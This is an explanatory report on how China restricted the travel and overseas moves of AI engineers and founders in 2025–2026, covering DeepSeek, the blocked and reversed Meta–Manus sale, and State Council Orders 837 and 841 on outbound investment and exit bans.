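It seems odd to guard DeepSeek's secrets with travel restrictions, because the company lets anyone download its models and its researchers publish papers about how they built them. The Decoder saw a sharp contrast between the restrictions and the company's image as a champion of open-source AI.

Part of the explanation is that engineers have tacit knowledge that papers and model weights leave out. DeepSeek's managers can also choose which results to publish and delay publishing a method until it no longer gives them an advantage, but an engineer can still accidentally reveal the company's plans.

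*Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) described a faster way for language models to handle long texts. A standard model compares each piece of text with every earlier piece, so the amount of computation grows steeply as the text gets longer. The new method makes only some of these comparisons and organises the calculations to suit the chips. It processed long texts up to 11 times faster, according to *DeepSeek's Next-Gen Tech Leaked Early; Liang Wenfeng Wins ACL2025 Best Paper Award*.

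Liang co-wrote the paper, which won a best-paper award at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology held in Vienna that summer. The same article reports that Yuan Jingyang, the first author, said while presenting the paper that DeepSeek would use the method in its next frontier model. The headline called this a leak, presumably because the method was already public but the plan to use it was not.

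Publishing also does little to ease the other fears. An American company might want DeepSeek's engineers even if they had published everything they knew, because it would be hiring them for their future ideas. A detained founder would be just as useful in a negotiation no matter how many models the company had given away.

In October 2026 the government proposed more formal limits on what AI companies could send abroad. Stan reports that the commerce and science ministries planned to add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. A large model would be covered if it used more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, had more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable. The draft would also ban exporting models trained on what China classes as "core data". Companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology.

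On 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and another AI company, MiniMax, had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' requests for comment. If the announcement is accurate, DeepSeek had official permission to release its models abroad while some of its staff needed permission to travel. These policies are compatible if officials want Chinese models to spread abroad but want the people who can build the next ones to stay in China.

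### DeepSeek staff in public since March 2025

DeepSeek kept a low profile for the rest of 2025. *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* (Thorbecke, 2025) reported in November that Liang had not appeared in public since meeting Xi in February and that the company had skipped nearly all major technology conferences. Chen Deli, a senior DeepSeek researcher, did speak publicly that month, at a conference in Wuzhen, in the company's home province. This does not prove that anyone refused DeepSeek's staff permission to travel, since a company can choose to avoid conferences. Liang also met potential investors by video in May 2026, according to GMT Eight, but many founders do that for convenience.

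Yuan's presentation may have been an exception. It is unclear whether Yuan spoke in Vienna or by video. It is also unclear whether Yuan was a DeepSeek employee, since the company wrote the paper with Peking University and other institutions. Even if Yuan did travel, that would not show that DeepSeek had permanently returned its researchers' passports.

Missing conferences may be a particular loss for DeepSeek's researchers. According to the Hoover Institution, more than half of the 356 researchers named on its main papers have never been affiliated with an institution outside China, so many of them may have few other chances to meet foreign colleagues in person.

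## Manus: a sale to Meta stopped and its founders kept in China

At DeepSeek, Chinese officials reportedly vetted investors before they could meet the company's leaders. With Manus, a startup that had moved from China to Singapore, officials stepped in only after the American company Meta bought it in December 2025. In March 2026, officials reportedly told two of Manus's founders that they could not leave China, and in April the government ordered the parties to undo the deal. By October, Manus had mainly Chinese owners and its founders could travel again.

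### From Wuhan and Beijing to Singapore

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that takes a goal from a user and works through the steps itself, such as browsing websites, writing code and producing a report. *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期* (宋, 2026), a critical history on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes the agent as built from other companies' models and open-source tools, without a large model of the company's own.

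Manus's founder, Xiao Hong, started an earlier software company in Wuhan around 2015. According to an analysis published by the legal directory Chambers, Manus began at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, a company founded in April 2022 whose engineers built the early version. The group set up a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., around 2023, about two years before its staff moved there.

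Manus launched by invitation only on 6 March 2025, when Chinese commentators were looking for the next DeepSeek. Resellers were soon asking tens of thousands of yuan for an invitation code. That spring the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus at a reported valuation of $500 million.

The US Treasury looked into Benchmark's investment in Manus, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026), and Caixin Global (2026) reports that Manus moved to Singapore in July 2025 amid American pressure. The company therefore had a reason to leave China unrelated to Chinese regulators.

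Accounts differ on what happened to the staff in the move. 宋 writes that Manus laid off most of its about 120 employees in China and kept 40-odd core staff, while Chambers cites media reports that most of the employees in China relocated. By December the company had 105 people in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

Other Chinese startups had taken the same route. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026), a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, calls it a common pattern. Startups set up offshore for foreign investment and looser rules on exports and data, but still draw on Chinese engineers and the Chinese market.

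### A sale agreed in ten days

*Manus第二季，浪子回头* (高 and 宋, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the sale. Manus was raising money in December 2025 when Meta asked to meet its core team to discuss working together. After a few rounds of talks, Meta's representatives told the whole team at a meeting that they wanted to buy the company. The two sides signed about ten days after first contact and announced the deal on 29 December. It was Meta's third most expensive deal, after WhatsApp and Scale AI, and Xiao was to become a Meta vice-president.

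Neither company published the price. Most reports put it at $2 billion or slightly more, but Chambers cites an estimate of $2.5 billion from the news site Axios. Investors later bought Manus back for $2 billion, which supports the lower figure, although the higher one may include money set aside to keep staff.

Caixin Global describes the purchase as an "acqui-hire", a deal made mainly to get a company's staff. By that description, Meta was poaching an entire team.

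### The review and the summons to Beijing

China's commerce ministry announced on 8 January 2026 that it would assess the deal with other agencies, as Caixin Global's *China to Review Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus* (2026) reported. The ministry named five areas of law: export control, technology imports and exports, outbound investment, cross-border data transfers and cross-border mergers. Chambers stresses that these were only lines of inquiry. The ministry has never announced that Manus or Meta broke any of these rules.

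On 25 March the Financial Times reported, citing three people, that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, had summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Both were based in Singapore. Bloomberg's summary of the report, *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), says officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China. They could still travel within the country, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*, and Manus was looking for lawyers and consultants to help settle the matter.

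It is not certain that this was a formal exit ban, and no authority has published a decision. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised the two to stay for the time being, which Chambers reads as guidance. The foreign ministry said on 26 March that it had no information, according to Caixin Global (2026), and the commerce ministry gave a similar answer a week later. When the restrictions ended, Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) called them 边控, the usual term for an order that border officers enforce.

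The distinction made little difference to their travel, because anyone the NDRC had just told to stay in the country would be taking a large risk by trying to leave.

### The order of 27 April

In a one-sentence decision, a security review office under the NDRC prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and required the parties to withdraw. The statement did not name Meta, as the Associated Press noted in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (OPB, 2026).

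The office acted under the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, which took effect in 2021. The NDRC and the commerce ministry administer them together. *The Manus Decision* (2026), by the American law firm Morgan Lewis, calls this the first publicly confirmed use of the review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

On paper, an American company had bought a Singaporean one, so it is not obvious why China's foreign investment rules applied. The rules cover investments that foreigners make in China "indirectly", and Chambers thinks the argument also relied on the word "project". A regulator could have looked beyond the Singapore entity to the product, technology and team, which began in Beijing and stayed much the same when the company's address changed. This is a lawyer's reconstruction, because the government has not explained its reasoning.

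The choice of law also had practical advantages for officials. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), by another American law firm, explains that controls on technology exports and data transfers do not let officials reverse a change of ownership. Antitrust law would have involved a long review, with evidence of harm to competition and a published, reasoned decision, neither of which the security review required. The security review also lets officials order the parties to dispose of shares or assets and restore the earlier position after an investment has gone ahead. Under Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law, nobody can appeal against the decision to the government or in court.

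### What Beijing objected to

Zhou infers four concerns: that advanced technology developed in China would go to a foreign buyer without approval, that data connected to China would go with it, that Manus had moved to Singapore to try to get around Chinese rules, and that the sale would strengthen the United States in an important field. State media emphasized the third concern most. Lianhe Zaobao reports that they accused Manus of 洗澡式出海, roughly "taking a bath before going abroad", meaning washing off its Chinese identity to avoid regulation.

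The complaint about Singapore reflects a real gap in export controls, because a relocation can transfer technology without any step that clearly needs a licence. The engineers leave as ordinary travellers and take their knowledge with them. A foreign company hires them, and they develop the next versions of the product abroad. The investors hold shares in that company or its foreign parent. An American buyer then gets the team, the code and the customers by buying only those shares.

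Copying the original code to a foreign server could still need a licence if the technology were on China's control list. Chambers finds no public evidence that Manus's technology was listed. The nearest entry covers speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interfaces, but only if designed specifically for Chinese or China's minority languages. Order 837, published five weeks after the decision, partly closes the gap in these controls by limiting the sending of technical staff abroad.

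The technology itself may not have been the government's main worry. Zhou describes Manus as an advanced agent system with valuable algorithms, but 宋 of Huxiu argues that it was fairly easy to copy and that its real assets were skill in putting a product together and the fame it won by being early. If 宋 is right, a rival could have rebuilt most of Manus without buying it, and the government was protecting something other than secret methods.

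Beijing may have been protecting the industry. The lawyer writing for Chambers describes a worrying pattern in which founders use China's data, cheap electricity and relatively inexpensive engineers to build a product, then move abroad and sell to an American company. On this view, the order was a warning to others. Dylan Loh, a political scientist quoted in NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026), also took it as a signal, and said Beijing wanted to stop talent, technology, data and capital from leaking.

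Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, admitted in a commentary that the decision's timing and force were unusual, but denied that it amounted to a ban on AI companies going abroad. What happened to Manus afterwards partly supports that denial.

### Undoing the deal

Meta maintained that the purchase complied with the law but still reversed it. From the start of June, it shut Manus and its staff out of its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). On 11 August, Manus told users that it would delete some data generated since 29 December, the day of the sale, to satisfy regulators in unnamed places. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that Manus asked the affected users to back up their data first.

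Shares and data are easier to return than knowledge. Meta had owned Manus for about five months before the separation in June, and had already built it into some of its own tools. An order can make Meta hand back the company, but Meta's engineers will remember anything useful they learned from their Manus colleagues. For a government worried about tacit knowledge, stopping a sale beforehand is much more useful than reversing it.

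Earlier shareholders bought Manus back for $2 billion. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) names Tencent and two Chinese venture capital firms, ZhenFund and HSG (formerly Sequoia China), as buyers. Benchmark did not take part, so the Chinese share of the company grew. The venture firms had already passed the proceeds of the sale on to their own investors. 智东西's *135亿！Manus收购案重大转机，传腾讯出手* (2026) says they planned to pay for the buyback with newly raised money instead of asking those investors to return them.

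The shareholders benefited from this. Meta had paid them in full, and they took the company back at the same price although it had grown quickly in the meantime. 高 and 宋 report that daily revenue rose from $300,000 to almost $1.5 million in three months. In October Manus raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, in a round led by the private equity firm Boyu Capital and the investment firm IDG. Someone close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao that the outcome had been good for all sides, and that Chinese regulators had achieved their aim of stopping the sale. 宋 is less optimistic about the company's prospects, because the large model developers built agents into their own products during the eight months that Manus lost.

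Manus has been independent since 1 September, with Xiao, Ji and a third founder, Zhang Tao, in charge. It released version 2.0 on 28 September and is preparing a product for China. In October it advertised 17 jobs, all in Beijing. But its overseas headquarters are still in Singapore, where it had more than a hundred staff in early December, and it has kept its presence in Japan and San Francisco.

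The Singapore team is therefore still abroad with all its know-how, and Beijing has apparently accepted that. If officials had mainly objected to engineers leaving China, they would probably have demanded that the engineers come back. The settlement fits better with an objection to an American company owning the team, although the jobs in Beijing suggest that Manus also had reason to rebuild in China. Any terms that officials set beyond the sale are not public.

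### Holding the founders as leverage

An order from Beijing has no direct force in Singapore or California, so Chinese officials could not seize the Singapore company's shares or make a foreign court cancel the sale. But they could pressure people and firms within their reach, and after the March meeting, those people included the two most important to the business.

Keeping founders in China puts pressure on several parties, even if the company has no address or assets there. The founders want to go home, so they have a strong reason to persuade the buyer and the other shareholders to settle. The buyer has paid for a team whose leaders cannot come to the office or take the jobs it planned for them. Other employees learn that they might not be able to leave if they visit their parents in China.

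Officials had other ways to apply pressure, because Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG all do business in China and Chinese companies buy a great deal of advertising from Meta. Outsiders cannot tell how much keeping the founders in China contributed to stopping the sale.

The order of events fits the idea that officials used the travel restrictions as leverage to undo the sale. They restricted the founders in March, shareholders bought the company back over the summer, and by late September Xiao was travelling between China and Singapore. Lianhe Zaobao's source said the restrictions on Ji had ended as well. But an ordinary investigation could follow the same order, because officials often keep the people they are questioning nearby until a case closes. No one has reported an explicit offer to let the founders go in return for undoing the sale.

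The restriction did little damage to Manus's business. 高 and 宋 write that the founders held daily video calls with staff in Singapore, that the team kept adding one or two features a week, and that none of the 150 employees left. Xiao used the time to study mathematics and large models, and Zhang took up rock climbing. An agent company can evidently run for some months with its leaders in another country. A company that depends on its founders to close sales or raise money in person might have suffered more.

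This form of pressure also has a weakness, since it works only if the person is in China. Xiao and Ji lived in Singapore and came to Beijing when the NDRC summoned them. Founders summoned after them may ask to meet by video instead. Refusing to come would have consequences, especially for anyone with parents, property or a second business in China, but some would still refuse.

### American money and the Singapore route

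Bloomberg reported in April that regulators planned to bar leading AI firms from accepting American capital without government approval. Fortune (2026) adds that Moonshot AI and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had already received warnings. Bloomberg published its report shortly before the Manus order of 27 April, although the guidance is often listed as a result of that decision. The Manus case may have influenced the guidance while officials were still reviewing it.

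The NDRC later denied part of the story. In *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open'*, Deng quotes its spokesman, Li Chao, as saying, "We have never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment." This does not rule out the approval requirement Bloomberg had described, because a government can require approval for every American investment without ever ordering a firm to refuse one. Li also said that foreign investment must not harm China's security and interests, which leaves room for such a requirement.

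An approval rule would let officials act earlier than they did with Manus. An American fund that buys a tenth of a startup may get a seat on the board, introductions to American buyers and a reason to want a sale. Benchmark invested in Manus eight months before the sale to Meta.

Manus may also change its legal home. In June it was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. 智东西 explains that this would prepare for a Hong Kong listing and let the Chinese investors, who planned to invest in dollars, keep their shares legally. Three weeks later, the Financial Times reported that Manus would continue as an independent Singapore company, according to DoNews' *消息称腾讯牵头回购Manus*. It is unclear whether the joint venture went ahead. Other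 startups with foreign holding companies also face the choice of whether to move their legal home back to China, but Manus is the only well-documented case of one considering it, and it did so under an order to undo its sale.

Founders still in China who move their companies to Singapore can no longer count on selling them to an American buyer. The companies can still hire foreigners, serve foreign customers and, if the United States allows it, take American money. O'Melveny advises companies to assume that Beijing may still intervene in any AI venture with Chinese origins, wherever it is based, and suggests that some buyers approach the NDRC before closing a deal.

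Lawyers cannot say how much of a connection to China is enough for a sale to be blocked. Manus had moved its headquarters out of China and closed its operations there, but its sale was still stopped. Fortune suggests that some founders will respond by starting their companies in Singapore or the United States. If they do, the country would lose them before they had hired or trained anyone in China.

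The Bloomberg columnist Ren (2026), in *Xi Is Right to Close the Pandora’s Box Manus Opened*, wrote that the decision had shocked venture capital investors and compared it to Beijing's halting of the payments company Ant Group's share sale in 2020. But the research consultancy Trivium China had forecast in January that Beijing would intervene, as it noted in *Beijing pulls a new lever* (2026). China later stopped another foreign purchase. Lianhe Zaobao reported in December that it had blocked the Japanese group SoftBank's $5.4 billion purchase of the Swiss company ABB's robotics business, because part of that business is in China.

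### Did Manus lead to the travel approval requirement?

Bloomberg revealed the travel approval requirement a month after the order on Manus. Its sources said the two were not necessarily connected, though many commentators treated one as the cause of the other.

The argument for a connection is that the travel requirement would have prevented most of the trouble. If Xiao, Ji and their core engineers had needed permission for each trip in the summer of 2025, they could hardly have moved the company to Singapore without officials noticing. Refusing a few trips would have been far simpler than reversing the sale, which took four months after the order and could not recover whatever Meta had learned. Bloomberg's September account of officials' worries after Meta's purchase gives this reading some support.

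The policy probably did not begin with Manus. DeepSeek's parent company was already holding passports in the month Manus launched, and the chip executive who spoke to Sing Tao had faced restrictions for even longer. If the approval requirement started at the beginning of 2026, it began within weeks of the sale and well before officials summoned the founders. That is fast for a new policy, but not for extending an existing one to more companies.

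The two controls also covered different kinds of people. The authorities restricted staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, which train leading models of their own, because their work was important. They restricted Xiao and Ji during an inquiry into the sale of Manus and lifted the restrictions when it ended. The Manus case probably hastened the spread of travel controls to private companies, but officials had already thought of such controls, and used them to some extent, before Meta made its offer.

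The two even moved in opposite directions in the autumn. On 28 September, the day Bloomberg reported the extension to families, Xiao was in Singapore for the launch of Manus 2.0. If he needed permission for that trip too, he received it.

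## The 2026 State Council rules on outbound investment and on leaving the country

Manus's engineers could move to Singapore in 2025 as ordinary travellers because no rule clearly treated the relocation of a team as a technology export. In the summer of 2026 the State Council published two regulations that made such moves riskier. Order 837, on outbound investment, limits the technology that companies may transfer abroad through their staff. Order 841, on exit and entry, lets ministries keep citizens in China for breaking technology-export rules. The dates and wording of Order 841 make it unlikely to be the legal basis of the travel approval requirement, though some commentators have taken it to be.

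### Order 837: exporting technology through people

Premier Li Qiang signed Order 837 on 5 May 2026, according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Justice, NDRC, and MOFCOM Officials Answer Reporters' Questions* (2026). That was eight days after the order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus, and some observers guessed that the case had prompted the regulation. Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion* notes that neither the regulation nor the official explanation mentions any particular case. Drafting took more than a year, and the State Council had included the subject in its legislative plan for 2025, so work began before Meta made its offer in December 2025. The drafters could still have added to the text afterwards.

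The order covers "investors" in mainland China, meaning companies, other organisations and resident individuals. They make an outbound investment when they use assets, shares, loans or guarantees to gain ownership or control of something abroad. A Chinese AI company that sets up a subsidiary in Singapore is an investor under the order.

Article 13 forbids investors to export technology, goods, services or related data that China has banned from export, and requires them to get permission for anything it has restricted. The same limits apply to four ways of transferring technology through people:

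- sending technical staff across the border;
- organising people to work in another country or region;
- giving technical guidance across the border;
- arranging cross-border training.

All four remain legal in themselves. A company may post an engineer to Singapore if the posting transfers no controlled technology. It needs a licence to transfer restricted technology and may not transfer prohibited technology. Article 13 therefore depends on what the engineer would transfer, whereas the approval list reportedly depends on how important the engineer is.

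Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, write that the part of Article 13 about people covers the common ways of disguising exports of controlled technology. They advise AI companies to check whether their overseas teams can access domestic systems, model parameters or research environments. For example, an engineer in Singapore who could still log in to a training cluster in Hangzhou would have access to far more information than they could remember.

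Article 13 covers postings and training, so it comes closer to controlling tacit knowledge than a rule about documents or equipment could. But a company would find it hard to apply for a licence to export such knowledge, because an engineer's experience is much harder to describe on a form than an algorithm is.

Article 14 of Order 837 leaves people's exit and entry to other laws, so the order gives border officers no power to stop anyone. Its penalties fall mainly on the investor. Under Article 27, the authorities can order an investor who has made a prohibited investment to sell the foreign shares or assets, and can fine one who refuses. They can also fine the responsible managers 50,000 to 100,000 yuan each. Xie and colleagues put the maximum fine on the investor at 10% of the investment, but the Chinese text in Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment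 Regulations* sets it at ten per thousand, or 1%. For most companies, a forced sale would be a much heavier penalty than a fine.

Article 15 adds a security review of outbound investments and of later sales of the assets involved. The American law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) writes in *中国对外投资规则迎来新变化* that this review may cover deals made entirely outside China, wherever the companies are registered. The firm discusses the implications for "offshore washing", in which startups with Chinese roots use foreign companies to raise money, move staff and prepare a sale. In the Manus case, officials had to apply rules on foreign investment in China to an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. Article 15 may give them a more direct way to stop similar sales.

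Tracking People's Daily, a newsletter on Chinese politics, says Article 13 could also give Beijing political leverage. A Western manufacturer that wanted to move part of its supply chain out of China might need its Chinese engineers to set up the new site, and Beijing could refuse to let them transfer the technology. The newsletter assumes the order covers foreign-owned companies in China, but notes officials have not clarified this.

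### Order 841: three new grounds for an exit ban

The State Council approved Order 841 on 29 June and published it on 31 July, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). Most of its 19 articles concern travel warnings, visa fraud and the agencies that help people with travel documents. Article 4 contains three grounds for banning a Chinese citizen from leaving the country. The table is based on the bilingual text in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

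| What the person did | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Got travel documents by fraud or crossed the border illegally, and received administrative detention for it | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years from the end of the penalty |
| Broke the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or the person's home province after an embassy or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years from the person's return to China |
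| Broke rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another relevant State Council department | No stated limit |

Officials have the most freedom when they ban someone from leaving over a technology-export breach. Ning Zhou (2026), of the law firm DLA Piper, points out in *China's new exit and entry regulation* that these bans have no fixed time limit. The 2013 exit law requires the issuing body to cancel a ban once the reasons for it no longer apply, but a ministry could argue for years that a technology remains sensitive.

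The test for a technology ban is also easier to meet, because possible harm is enough, whereas the ground for offences abroad requires conduct that endangers security. A ban for border offences can follow only after the person has received a penalty, but Article 4 does not require a fine, a charge or a verdict before a technology ban. A ministry could apparently decide on its own that someone had broken the rules. The Chinese text ends its list of those rules with 等, which can mean "and so on", so a breach of data-export rules might also count.

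Song and Guan stress that there must still be a breach. Chen, Duan and Xie (2026), also of Han Kun, explain in *出境入境管理的新变化与实务提示* how this ground supports Article 13 of Order 837. A company that posts an engineer abroad to transfer restricted technology without a licence breaks Article 13, and an engineer who personally broke the export rules could receive an exit ban. The three lawyers advise companies to review such trips in advance as part of their export-control checks.

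Article 3 could affect many more researchers than the new bans do. It requires people applying to leave China to give true and lawful reasons, and lets immigration officers ask for documents and electronic data to check them. Officers can refuse a passport to anyone who lies, or stop them from leaving. For example, they could stop an engineer who claimed to be going on holiday while carrying a signed job offer from a Californian laboratory, even if taking the job was legal.

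Article 2 requires the authorities to warn travellers about wars, crime, disasters and disease, and to discourage them from visiting the most dangerous places. It is a poor basis for the private advice AI leaders received in 2025 to avoid the United States, because officials would first have to rate the country as extremely dangerous. Even then, Article 2 would only allow them to discourage people from going.

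### Written reasons and their exception

Article 6 requires that a banned person be given written reasons and a list of remedies. Guo Yongliang, a professor at the China People's Police University, praised the regulation for its clearer channels for remedies. His comments appear in Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026), a China Daily article on a government website.

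The national security exception could cover most AI cases, because a ministry that bans someone for breaching technology-export rules has already found a possible danger to industrial or technological security.

Border officers may be unable to explain the ban either, because Article 6 has them pass on only what the deciding authority put in its notice. A researcher could then learn of the ban at the airport without learning who issued it. Article 6 does not specify the remedies, and a person would struggle to use any of them without knowing who made the decision.

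### Is Order 841 the legal basis of the travel approval requirement?

The law firm CMS writes in *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) that Orders 841 and 837 provide "an express legal basis" for restricting travel in cases involving technology exports. This is correct for people who have broken the export rules, but some news reports made the power sound much wider. AFP began its report with exit bans on people "deemed to endanger" industrial or technological security, and mentioned only in the next paragraph that they must have broken technology rules. Readers who missed that condition could easily conclude that a ministry may now stop anyone with valuable knowledge from leaving the country, which is close to how the approval list reportedly works.

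The travel approval requirement was reportedly in place by May 2026, but Order 841 took effect only on 15 September, so the order cannot have been the original basis for the requirement.

Officials could have adopted Order 841 as a basis later, but it does not fit what they reportedly do. Article 4 lets them bar people who have broken a rule from leaving the country, while the approval list reportedly contains people whose work is important. Song and Guan read the provision as ruling out restrictions based only on occupation or employer, and they say the order does not create a new system of exit approval. They are private lawyers advising clients, and a ministry may read the order differently, but the wording supports them, since it provides for exit bans and has no procedure for approving individual trips.

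Article 12(5) of the 2013 law, the national-security ground, is a more likely basis. It was already in force when the requirement began, and it doesn't require a past breach, so a State Council department could select people based on how important their knowledge is. The department could use the same power against an executive's spouse or child if it believed their departure created a risk.

Article 12(5) still does not fully match the reported restrictions, because it lets officials forbid someone to leave, while Bloomberg's sources described people who may leave with permission. Officials might treat each refusal as a separate decision under Article 12(5). Or they might ask for advance notice informally and issue a ban only if someone ignored them, in which case the requirement to give notice would have no published legal basis.

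Another possible explanation is China's law on guarding state secrets, which requires people with access to state secrets to get approval before going abroad. This closely resembles the reported requirement. The law would explain the restrictions on the chip executive who told Sing Tao about belonging to a group with such access, but not a requirement for private AI staff who have never handled classified material, unless the authorities had begun to classify their work.

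No official has named any of these laws as the basis for the travel curbs. Which law applies matters to researchers because under Order 841 they can protect themselves by following the export rules, while under Article 12(5) even perfect compliance would not guarantee that they could travel.

### Which AI technologies the export rules cover

Article 13 of Order 837 and the technology ban in Order 841 both depend on what China's export rules control. The rules' coverage of AI was still changing in late 2026. The control list in force when Meta bought Manus covered so little of AI that a company could send most model-training engineers abroad without clearly needing a licence.

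In July 2026 Reuters reported talks on limiting overseas access to Chinese AI models. If the limits took the form of export controls, they would also affect the people who build the models. If the government's additions to the list of controlled technologies, proposed in October, take effect, many more engineers will work with controlled technology, and more of them could receive an exit ban for breaching the controls.

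It is less clear whether an engineer's general skill would count as controlled technology. Model weights and written training methods are easy to identify. But an engineer who has spent three years on a controlled model also knows many things that would help with any other model, and a regulator would have to decide which parts of the engineer's knowledge were controlled.

### How the rules would apply to one engineer

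Suppose an engineer at a private AI company in Hangzhou leads the training of a model covered by the export rules, and the methods behind it need an export licence. Which rules apply depends on what the engineer does. If the engineer is on the approval list, they also need permission for each trip, however harmless.

An engineer attending a four-day conference in Seoul would not normally fall under Order 837, because they are not making or supporting an investment abroad. Order 841 requires them to give the true purpose of the trip if officers ask. A talk about a method their company has already published should cause little difficulty, and for an engineer who keeps to published work, the main obstacle would be the approval list. But Song and Guan warn companies that people could transfer controlled technology in conversation, so explaining an unpublished training method over dinner might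 break the export rules. A ministry could then ban the engineer from leaving again if it found a possible danger to technological security.

Article 13 applies most clearly if the company sends the engineer to work at its Singapore subsidiary. The company may not use the posting to transfer prohibited technology, and it needs a licence to transfer restricted technology. Working with local staff every day would make a transfer hard to avoid. If the company went ahead without a licence, it would be responsible under Order 837, and the engineer could face a ban under Order 841 if they also broke the rules themselves. A posting to Hong Kong would raise the same problem, because Article 32 applies the investment rules there by reference.

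If the engineer resigns and joins an American rival, Order 837 probably does not apply, because the old employer has not sent anyone abroad and taking a salaried job is not an investment. The order could apply if the engineer also put money into the new company, since resident individuals count as investors. The government has yet to write the detailed rules for individuals (Han Kun, 2026).

Order 841 does not forbid anyone to take a foreign job either. The engineer would break the export rules only by giving the new employer controlled technology without a licence, and by then they would probably be in California. An exit ban would have no effect unless they returned to China and tried to leave again. Article 12(5) would be more useful to officials before the engineer left, because it lets a department act on what it expects to happen.

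The engineer might instead stay in Hangzhou and advise colleagues in Singapore by video. No travel rule would apply, even if the engineer were on the approval list. But Article 13 covers technical guidance across the border, and Geopolitechs notes that remote support may count as a transfer, so the company would need the same licence as for a posting. If the engineer broke the export rules on the call, a ministry could ban them from leaving China, but the ban would not stop further calls.

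If the engineer gave the same advice to a friend at an unrelated foreign company, Order 837 would probably not apply, because no outbound investment is involved, but the ordinary export rules still would. Enforcing them would be difficult unless someone reported the conversation or the authorities were monitoring it.

### Official purpose and public alarm

Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) lists standardising exit and entry and protecting travellers' rights as purposes of Order 841, along with the broad aim of protecting China's sovereignty, security and development interests. The announcement describes safety warnings and new application requirements, but does not mention technology exports.

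Officials who briefed the press said the order was mainly meant to fill gaps in the protection of Chinese citizens abroad, the entry of foreigners and the regulation of travel agencies, according to Song and Guan. Outside analysts paid more attention to the technology ban. The consultancy Trivium China called the rules "another indication of just how serious China is" about stopping transfers of important technology and know-how, as quoted in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

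Many people in China worried about their own travel. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a news report carried by ChinaTechNews.com, quotes Miles Zheng, a Beijing resident who felt no panic until social media filled with warnings about 15 September. Another resident said colleagues were discussing whether to apply for new passports before that date. The report attributes some of the fear to memories of the pandemic, when leaving the country was difficult.

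The Cyberspace Administration of China, which monitors online discussion, tried to calm these worries in a post the week before the order took effect. It said the order was aimed at illegal activity across borders and not at ordinary people who had a lawful reason for their trip. The state-run Global Times accused foreign media of exaggerating and described the rules as a refinement of existing ones.

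The reassurance is probably justified for most tourists and students, since Article 4 applies only to people who have broken the law. It is less useful to AI engineers, because the legality of their ordinary work with foreign colleagues can depend on a list that the government is expanding, and the travel approval requirement reportedly applies to people who haven't been accused of breaking any law.

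### Criticism of the new powers

Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026), an advocacy group, objects most strongly to the exit ban for offences committed abroad. An embassy can verify what someone did, and a provincial government can then impose the ban without a court, a charge or a chance to present a defence. HRIC asks whether attending a rally, giving an interview or donating to an organisation might count as endangering national security. Because the decision is made after the person returns to China, they may learn of it only when they can no longer leave.

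This criticism matters for AI researchers who work abroad, even if they stay out of politics. A Chinese engineer at an American laboratory might wonder whether officials would treat that work as harmful to national interests. Article 4 applies only to unlawful or criminal activity, so it should not cover an ordinary job, but the engineer would have to trust a department or provincial government to respect that limit.

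Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that authorities could define security and criminal activity vaguely and adjust the definitions easily. Chong pointed to Min Zin, an American political analyst whom Chinese authorities detained in Yunnan in June. China said Min Zin was suspected of breaking Chinese law. The case suggests that officials can define security offences broadly, but it involved a foreigner detained before Order 841 existed, so it is not evidence of how they will use Article 4.

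Other critics worry that exit bans are becoming more common. According to the report on ChinaTechNews.com, the Spain-based human-rights group Safeguard Defenders counted about 136,000 court verdicts imposing them in 2025, roughly ten times as many as five years earlier. Courts issued those bans, whereas ministries would issue the technology bans under Order 841. The figure shows that Chinese authorities use exit bans routinely, but not how often they will use the new power against engineers.

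### Enforcement since September

No exit ban under the technology ground appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that ministries have not used the ground, because China does not publicise exit bans and people often learn of one only when they try to travel. An investigation into a technology export could also easily take longer than the eleven weeks since the order took effect.

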